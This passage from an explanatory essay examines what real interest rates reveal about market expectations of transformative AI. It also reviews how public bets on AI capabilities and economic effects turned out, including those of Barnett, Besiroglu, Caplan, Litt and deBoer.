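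How much to borrow is another matter, because debt hurts most in the worlds where the borrower survives. Suppose people value spending by its logarithm, as in the earlier calculation for risk-averse bettors, and the interest rate just balances their impatience. They should then choose

$$\frac{\text{spending before the danger}}{\text{spending after it}}=\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance should spend about 11% more beforehand than afterwards, which many people could do by saving less, without borrowing. At 50% they should spend twice as much, and at 90% ten times as much. So Caplan's challenge has force against people who think extinction is likely within a few years, but not against the many who worry about a 10% risk, or about a larger one spread over the rest of the century.

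Even the first group may have reasons not to borrow. Like Colbourn, they may not find a lender, and an ordinary loan usually requires repayments right away. They may not get much pleasure from extra spending. If they want to reduce the danger, they could borrow to fund work on AI safety, which Chow and his co-authors call "impatient philanthropy". But someone who expects better opportunities later would want to save money for those.

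Savings may also be worth more than usual if things go well. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes a model in which AI takes over workers' jobs and the income goes to the people who control the AI systems. How much AI labour each household controls depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. A person who expected this world, and thought they had a decent chance of living in it, would be unwise to enter it in debt.

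### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

One person's borrowing doesn't affect interest rates, but if most investors expected extinction, they would save less and try to borrow more, and rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that expecting an economic boom would have the same effect, because people who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today.

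The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule,

$$r=\rho+\theta g,$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is how much people discount the future, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption and $\theta$ measures how much they dislike uneven spending over time. A higher risk of extinction raises $\rho$, and a boom raises $g$. With $\rho=1\%$ and $\theta=1$, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, the level the economists use for a boom caused by AI, gives 31%.

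Their forum post puts several AI timelines into a fuller model. In that model, if transformative AI arrives, it has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (roughly Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast) | about 3 points |
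| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and the economists concluded that markets were decisively rejecting the shortest timelines. The low rate is good evidence that investors didn't believe in a 50% chance within five or ten years, because real rates in the economists' data had never gone above 5%. It is much weaker evidence against a moderate chance by 2043, because the model predicts a rate of 2.8% even without AI. That is 1.2 points too high, an error about as large as the whole effect of a 20% chance.

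The model also can't show whether investors expect AI to be safe or deadly, because both expectations would produce similar rates. With Cotra's timeline, the rate would be 5.8% if transformative AI were certain to be safe and 6.3% if it were certain to kill everyone.

The evidence linking real interest rates to growth comes from inflation-linked bonds, which measure real rates fairly directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to be followed by faster growth over the next ten years or more. These periods overlap a great deal, so there are fewer independent cases than there appear to be in the charts, but Chow and colleagues found a similar relationship using forecasts from up to 89 countries. There is almost no direct evidence linking real rates to extinction risk, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals, such as one from Malawi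 where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

Anyone who thinks markets underestimate the risk of extinction can bet against long-term government bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Paul Christiano has written that he has done this. A rise of three percentage points would cut the price of a fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds by roughly 60%. The bet pays off only if other investors become worried early enough for the bettor to collect, so it would pay nothing if AI killed everyone overnight.

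### Why rates might stay low anyway

The Ramsey rule leaves out uncertainty. If growth varies from its average with variance $V$, a standard version is

$$r=\rho+\theta g-\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2V.$$

Investors who think AI could make them either very rich or unemployed may save more as a precaution, which pushes interest rates down. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this, along with two cases where rates wouldn't rise even if a boom were certain. People might care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's, or AI might create so many desirable new goods that an extra dollar stays as useful as before. Expecting extinction would still raise rates in both cases.

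Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". An earlier post from the same blog, *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023), argues that if AI makes some things much cheaper but not others, and only some people benefit, inflation will differ from person to person, and so will the real interest rate. Inflation-linked bonds avoid the need to guess future inflation, but they still use one price index for everybody.

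In Maresca's model, by contrast, competition for wealth before AI arrives raises the one-year interest rate to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. If he is right, low rates are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon.

### What rates have done since

Real rates have gone up. Many estimates of the *natural* rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had faded, have risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. This rise is close to what the model above predicts for a 20% chance by 2043, which might suggest that AI is responsible, but that prediction is for a different rate.

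The rise in the natural rate doesn't match the timing of AI news. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, added up the changes in four estimates of the natural rate during the three-day windows around major AI releases. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, when they should have risen if AI news were driving the increase. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and central bank meetings explained none of it. The data end in 2025, and investors may have learned about AI outside these windows, but the rise is still mostly unexplained.

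*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looked at longer windows around 30 AI releases and also found that long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. The falls lasted about six weeks. They were concentrated around the 17 releases where the Metaculus crowd's forecast date for general AI moved earlier, so yields fell most when AI seemed to be progressing faster.

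This is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. Taken literally, the result would mean the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by about 0.1 points. If the effects added up, 30 releases would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 points a year, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations: the gains from AI may go mostly to wealthy people who save a lot, or investors may expect AI to improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

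The pattern may also depend on which releases one counts. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reproduces the fall in yields around closed-model releases, but finds that yields rose by about 0.1 points around the typical release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. With both kinds included, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

Economists disagree about whether AI should raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise the natural rate by increasing demand for investment. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI will hold down costs and inflation, which implies a lower natural rate. A Reuters columnist argued in 2026 that AI was already helping to push up long-term yields, alongside an oil shock and inflation, and cited a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI investment over five years. If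 he is right, demand for data centres could raise rates even if no investor expects extinction or 30% growth.

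## How have the bets about AI turned out?

Sceptics have lost, or now expect to lose, nearly every well-known bet about what AI can do. Their record on AI's economic effects is much less clear. Only one economic bet has effectively been decided, against a man who expected the AI market to crash. The sceptics' best cases come from offers that the other side never accepted.

| Claim | For | Against | Made | Stakes | Deadline | State |
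|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine passes a strict Turing test | Ray Kurzweil | Mitchell Kapor | 2002 | Even | End of 2029 | Open |
| AI reaches at least two of seven milestones | Tomás B. | Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu | 2022 | $500 each | 1 January 2026 | Conceded in 2023 |
| The same | Nathan Helm-Burger ($1,500) | Barnett and Besiroglu ($500) | 2022 | 3:1 | 1 January 2030 | Conceded in 2023 |
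| AI gets an A on five of six economics exams | Barnett | Bryan Caplan | January 2023 | $500 each | 30 January 2029 | Apparently unsettled; Caplan expects to lose |
| World output quadruples or halves | Holden Karnofsky ($1,000) | Caplan ($5,000) | About 2024 | 1:5 | End of 2044 | Open |
| AI writes mathematics papers of the highest standard | Besiroglu | Daniel Litt | March 2025 | Litt gave 3:1 | March 2030 | Open; Litt expects to lose |
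| The AI market crashes | Remmelt Ellen ($5,000) | Marcus Abramovitch ($25,000) | 2025 | 1:5 | End of 2026 | Ellen can no longer win |
| AGI arrives | Offered to Elon Musk | Gary Marcus | 2022 | $100,000 | End of 2029 | Not accepted |
| AI is smarter than any human | Offered to Musk | Marcus | 2024 | $1 million | End of 2025 | Not accepted |
| AI pushes the US economy outside 17 limits | Offered to Scott Alexander | Freddie deBoer | February 2026 | $5,000 | 14 February 2029 | Apparently not accepted |

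### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

In April 2022, a LessWrong post put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. The researchers Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was far too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones. Seven months later, Barnett reviewed the list and found a mistake in almost every item.

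| Milestone | Barnett's view in November 2022 |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Guessing already scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run that uses $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices, or more than $10^{30}$ operations | Computing power was doubling every six months, and another 3.5 years of that would be enough |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
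| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark | Incorrect programs could pass its tests |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Paul Christiano may have exaggerated how hard this was |
| A robot that unloads a dishwasher reliably at close to human speed | Still probably right |
| A self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than this in a lifetime |

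The bet had another weakness, which is that AI had seven ways to succeed and needed only two. Suppose each milestone had a 25% chance of being reached by 2026, independently of the others. The chance of AI reaching no more than one would be

$$0.75^7+7\times0.25\times0.75^6\approx44\%.$$

So even someone who considered every milestone unlikely should have refused to bet at even odds. (If the milestones tend to arrive together, the chance is somewhat higher.)

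Critics complained that the longer bet didn't contradict the LessWrong post. To accept it, someone had to think that AI had at least a 75% chance of reaching two milestones by 2030, and a person could give dangerous AI a 30% chance without believing that. Barnett replied that the milestones fell far short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI was near should find them easy. But when he announced who had accepted, he said he expected to lose the 2030 bet. He had made it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

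The jump in MATH scores in mid-2022 led Barnett to download the benchmark and read the problems himself, instead of relying on the examples in blog posts. Many were so routine that ordinary mathematical software could solve them. The previous record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old and weak model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, and by November he thought he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, days after GPT-4 came out, because he thought he could win only on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded in December, and both men paid.

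They were right to concede. AI won Olympiad gold in July 2025, and one reader later counted all the benchmark and mathematics milestones as met, leaving only the robot and the Tesla. Those two may be weaker evidence of AI's limits than they seem, because a machine could be good enough without meeting the terms, which require Tesla to publish its error rate and the robot's makers to show its speed and failures.

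### Caplan's exams

ChatGPT got a D on Bryan Caplan's latest labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan estimated that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised, and doubted that AI was an exception. Barnett disagreed and made a bet with him, paying $500 in advance. By 30 January 2029, an AI system that Barnett chooses will take Caplan's six most recent midterms, once each. Barnett wins if it gets at least an A− on five of them. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to Alex Tabarrok or another economist.

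Three months later, GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. As Caplan, in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, admitted, he would have expected a C that year, a B within three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of six exams has a 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As is

$$\frac{6+1}{2^6}=\frac{7}{64}\approx11\%,$$

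so he had thought he was about 89% likely to win. After GPT-4's result he put his chance at 10–15%, which is what we'd expect if AI had about a 90% chance of an A on each exam.

One explanation was that GPT-4 had seen the answers, since Caplan had put the exam on his blog. Friends assured him that the model's training data were too old for that. A new exam from the autumn of 2023 was a better test, and GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, another clear A, according to *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. Caplan had an obvious interest in finding mistakes, so his grades are more convincing than Barnett's would be. (Barnett had also graded the first exam himself. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett gave it an A too, but wasn't yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet.)

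Caplan has changed his mind about the exams, but he said he was not conceding, and he doesn't appear to have settled the bet since. He has little reason to hurry, because he already holds Barnett's money and inflation reduces the real value of what he would have to repay. In February 2025, a related market listed on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning. A loss would be rare for him, as Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) counted more than 20 public bets over nearly two decades without one.

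The mistake came from a method that had worked well for him before. One of his readers pointed out that if 95% of new technologies disappoint, someone who always bets on disappointment will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters. In forecast-scoring terms, the method can be well calibrated but has no discrimination.

### Litt's mathematics papers

By March 2025 Besiroglu was betting on fast progress, against Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who often criticises hype about AI. Litt gave him odds of three to one, so Litt would break even on average if AI had a 25% chance of success.

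Besiroglu and Litt describe the bet slightly differently. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*, says the best AI systems of March 2030 must be able to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, published in 2025. The systems can use up to $100,000 of computing per paper and must work without detailed mathematical guidance. In Litt's version, the papers must match "the best few papers published in 2025" at a cost comparable to that of human experts. That sounds like a higher standard than a typical *Annals* paper, though the difference may not matter much in practice because Litt is the judge.

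Litt hasn't conceded the bet, although he is widely reported to have given up on it. In a statement quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he wrote that he now expects to lose. His probability that AI will succeed must therefore have risen from below 25%, if he made the bet to win, to above 50% in about a year. He said his timelines had changed slowly over that year, so he wasn't reacting to a single result.

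But AI's results in mathematics were improving. At the end of 2025, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026), AI was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. Then a group of mathematicians gave AI companies a week to prove ten of the group's unreleased results. OpenAI's model produced five proofs that appeared correct, and Google DeepMind's system produced six, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Litt said this was better than he had expected.

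Besiroglu needs AI systems to produce papers, not just proofs, to win the bet, and they were still bad at writing up their results when Ajeya Cotra reviewed her forecasts in August 2026. In April 2026, traders on Besiroglu's market gave him a 63% chance of winning, far above the 25% implied by the original odds. Litt expects to lose, but the traders' estimate still gave him a 37% chance of winning.

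### A crash that did not come

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of AI companies, thinks they are spending too much on data centres to run products that competitors can easily copy. In 2024 he put the chance of a large fall in AI investment and share prices within five years at 80% or more (*If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, 2024). The following year he bet $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Their terms, set out in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, defined a crash as meeting at least two of three conditions.

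| Company | Condition for a crash | Reported figures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Revenue below $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026 | $13.1 billion in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Revenue below $400 million in 2025 or 2026 | Annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 |
| Nvidia | Data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion in any quarter | $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026 |

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from a reader's comment in early 2026, which quotes the companies and press reports. Fortune reported the figure for Nvidia. The reader calculated that both AI companies had already passed their thresholds for 2026 by the end of February. A later collapse could not change that, so Ellen could meet at most one condition. Abramovitch agreed and asked Ellen for payment.

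The bet was a poor test of Ellen's view. OpenAI's revenue would have had to fall almost 90% from its 2025 level to meet the condition for 2026, but Ellen thought investment would probably collapse while most customers kept paying for their subscriptions. He could therefore have been right about the crash and still lost the bet, depending on what happened to Nvidia.

Ellen gave himself about a 25% chance of winning and Abramovitch gave him about 4%. An observer who considers the result should therefore multiply the odds that Abramovitch's forecast was the better one by only $0.96/0.75$, or about 1.3, because both men had thought a crash by 2026 unlikely. Ellen later lowered his own figure to one in eight. That is below the bet's implied probability of one in six, and by his own estimate he could now expect to lose

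$$\frac{7}{8}\times\$5{,}000-\frac{1}{8}\times\$25{,}000=\$1{,}250.$$

He acknowledged this in the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, where he said he would keep to the bet but still thought a crash was fairly likely.

### Offers that were not accepted

In 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, and Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. When Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it, but Musk didn't accept either offer.

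Marcus would have won the second bet on almost any sensible reading. The longest 50% time horizon that METR had measured by January 2026 was under five hours, while human experts routinely finish projects that take months. But the outcome is weak evidence of how fast AI is progressing, since many people with short AI timelines would also have bet against Musk.

In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, Freddie deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would stay roughly normal until February 2029. He made the offer because, he complained, commentators treat extreme predictions about AI as common sense and demand nothing but patience from the people who make them. He chose economic statistics because terms such as AGI "let people move the goalposts endlessly", as Kling quotes him in *AI and the Economy*.

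Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists his 17 conditions, all of which must hold for him to win. Most allow for enormous changes, so he could win even in a world that an economist might well call transformed. Unemployment could reach 18%, the stock market could fall by 60%, and employment in professional and business services could shrink by a third. Labour productivity could grow by up to 20% in three years, or about 6% a year, which is roughly three times its usual rate.

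One condition is much tighter than it looks. It says that no single occupational category in the official labour statistics may lose half its jobs. The statistics have 22 broad groups of civilian occupations and about 800 detailed ones, and deBoer's wording doesn't make clear which he means. Suppose each category has a one-in-a-thousand chance of halving within three years, for whatever reason. The chance that at least one does is

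$$1-0.999^{22}\approx2\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad1-0.999^{800}\approx55\%.$$

Some small occupations, such as translators, are also directly exposed to AI. This ambiguity may explain why traders in February 2026 gave deBoer only a 61% chance of winning, even though some of them thought every other condition was nearly certain to hold. He could easily fix the problem by counting only categories with at least, say, a million workers.

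Alexander apparently didn't accept, but the best available report of his response is poor. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), an automated summary of a discussion, says he "balked". It also says US unemployment reached 15% in the 2008 financial crisis, but the actual peak was about 10%. Alexander could have turned the offer down without abandoning his views, because even the *AI 2027* scenario, adjusted for the slower pace of events, could reach superintelligence as late as mid-2029, after the bet would have ended.

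### Do sceptics lose on capabilities and win on economics?

Every result on capabilities so far has favored the side that expected faster progress. Barnett and Besiroglu conceded, and Caplan and Litt expect to lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky won his Olympiad bet with Christiano, and Alexander won his bet on image generators, as an independent judge confirmed in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

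We should be careful about counting these as separate results. If five bets were independent and each side had an even chance, the same side would win all five only about 6% of the time. But language models and related systems improved faster than most people expected, and this one development lies behind all five outcomes. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the formula for the effective number of questions gives

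$$\frac{5}{1+4\times0.5}\approx1.7.$$

The correlation is a guess, but five victories could easily be worth fewer than two independent ones.

The timing of the bets also makes the sceptics' record look worse, as it did with the milestones in the surveys of researchers. Someone who bets on AI can win early, but a sceptic has to wait for the deadline, so it is fairer to count only bets whose deadlines have passed. AI succeeded in all three of these: Barnett and Besiroglu's shorter bet, Alexander's bet and the Olympiad bet. The sceptics' record on capabilities is still poor by this count, but it consists of only three related bets.

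The same few people also appear repeatedly. Barnett and Besiroglu are each on both sides of the table, and Caplan accounts for much of the opposition. They mostly bet on tests with clear answers, the kind of task on which AI has improved fastest. Barnett said he and Besiroglu focused on benchmarks because these were fairly neutral between rival views of how AI will develop. Even people who expect AI to have almost no economic impact before AGI would expect it to do well on benchmarks first. That made the bet suitable for more people, but it did not test the disagreement about AI's effects.

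Bets on AI's economic effects have almost no track record. Ellen's opponent won by betting that the market would not change drastically, and Marcus and deBoer were also betting against drastic change. Bets on a dramatic economic event within three years, whether a crash or a boom, are usually bad. This would probably be true even if AI were going to transform the economy in the 2030s, so these bets give little support to sceptics about the longer run.

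The bet between Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is a much better test. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or no more than half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling output in 20 years takes growth of about 7.2% a year, and Karnofsky believes he would have lost the same bet in every earlier 20-year period. He breaks even on average if the combined chance of the two extremes is one in six.

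The bet covers both extremes, so Karnofsky can bet on AI having a huge effect without saying whether it will be good or bad. But a win wouldn't show whether he had expected the right extreme, or that AI was the cause, since a nuclear war could also halve the world's output. Caplan decides the result himself and has promised to count goods that official statistics miss, such as things that AI systems build in space for their own purposes.

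Two bets with nearer deadlines could still give sceptics a win on capabilities. One is Marcus's bet with Brundage, which ends in 2027. In the other, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the futurist Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Each judge questions the candidates for hours, so fooling people in a short conversation wouldn't be enough, and a win for Kapor would partly reflect how demanding the test is. In February 2025, traders on Manifold put the chance of a machine passing in time at 63%.

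### Did the losers change their minds?

Most people who lost bets about AI updated their forecasts, usually before they had lost. Barnett's case is the best documented. In December 2022, three months before he conceded his bet, he published *Updating my AI timelines*, which gave a median date of 2047 for transformative AI. He defined this as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% in a year or has a comparable effect. His single most likely date was around 2035, but his median was much later because he allowed for regulation, unrelated disasters and a 15% chance that he was fundamentally wrong about the whole subject.

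He gives several reasons for moving his dates earlier, and the lost bet isn't among them. First, after seeing ChatGPT, he came to believe that language models could learn to reason over many steps. He attributed this change to his own earlier ignorance, since he thought GPT-3 could already do most of what impressed him. He had also built a model that gave a median of 2037, much earlier than he had intuitively expected, and had underestimated how quickly companies could increase their spending on training. He now expected regulation to cause a delay of 3 to 10 years instead of 20. Finally, almost everyone else was moving their dates earlier, which he treated as evidence even after allowing for a bandwagon effect.

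A reader argued that if the bet was meant to test the claim that AI would become dangerous between 2025 and 2029, losing it so early should have made Barnett accept the claim. Barnett replied that this depended on what people meant by AGI. Over two years, his median date for AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his date for AI that radically changes human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. His answer is reasonable, because the bet's milestones were mostly exams.

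Barnett and Besiroglu's later bets are even better evidence that they had changed their minds. Nine months after offering to bet against rapid progress, Barnett paid Caplan $500 to bet on it. Besiroglu took longer, but his bet with Litt was also on rapid progress.

Caplan changed his mind about a narrower question. He wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him and that AI was the exception to his rule about new technologies. When he later bet with Karnofsky, he still expected AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. These views are consistent, because an AI system can get an A in economics without having much effect on the economy. But GPT-4 apparently did little to change his view of the question he and Karnofsky care about most.

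It is hard to say how much the bets themselves contributed, because all these people also saw the same new AI systems as everyone else. Barnett's bet clearly gave him a reason to read the MATH problems and check his other milestones. He did this only after offering the bet, which cost him money, and he was shocked at how badly he had reasoned.

The offer to bet also seems to have influenced the person who wrote the original warning on LessWrong. The writer retracted it soon after Barnett and Besiroglu replied, mainly because it wasn't constructive, and praised their post as a better example of how to disagree. No bet had been settled by then. Three years later, another reader argued that the warning had been right.
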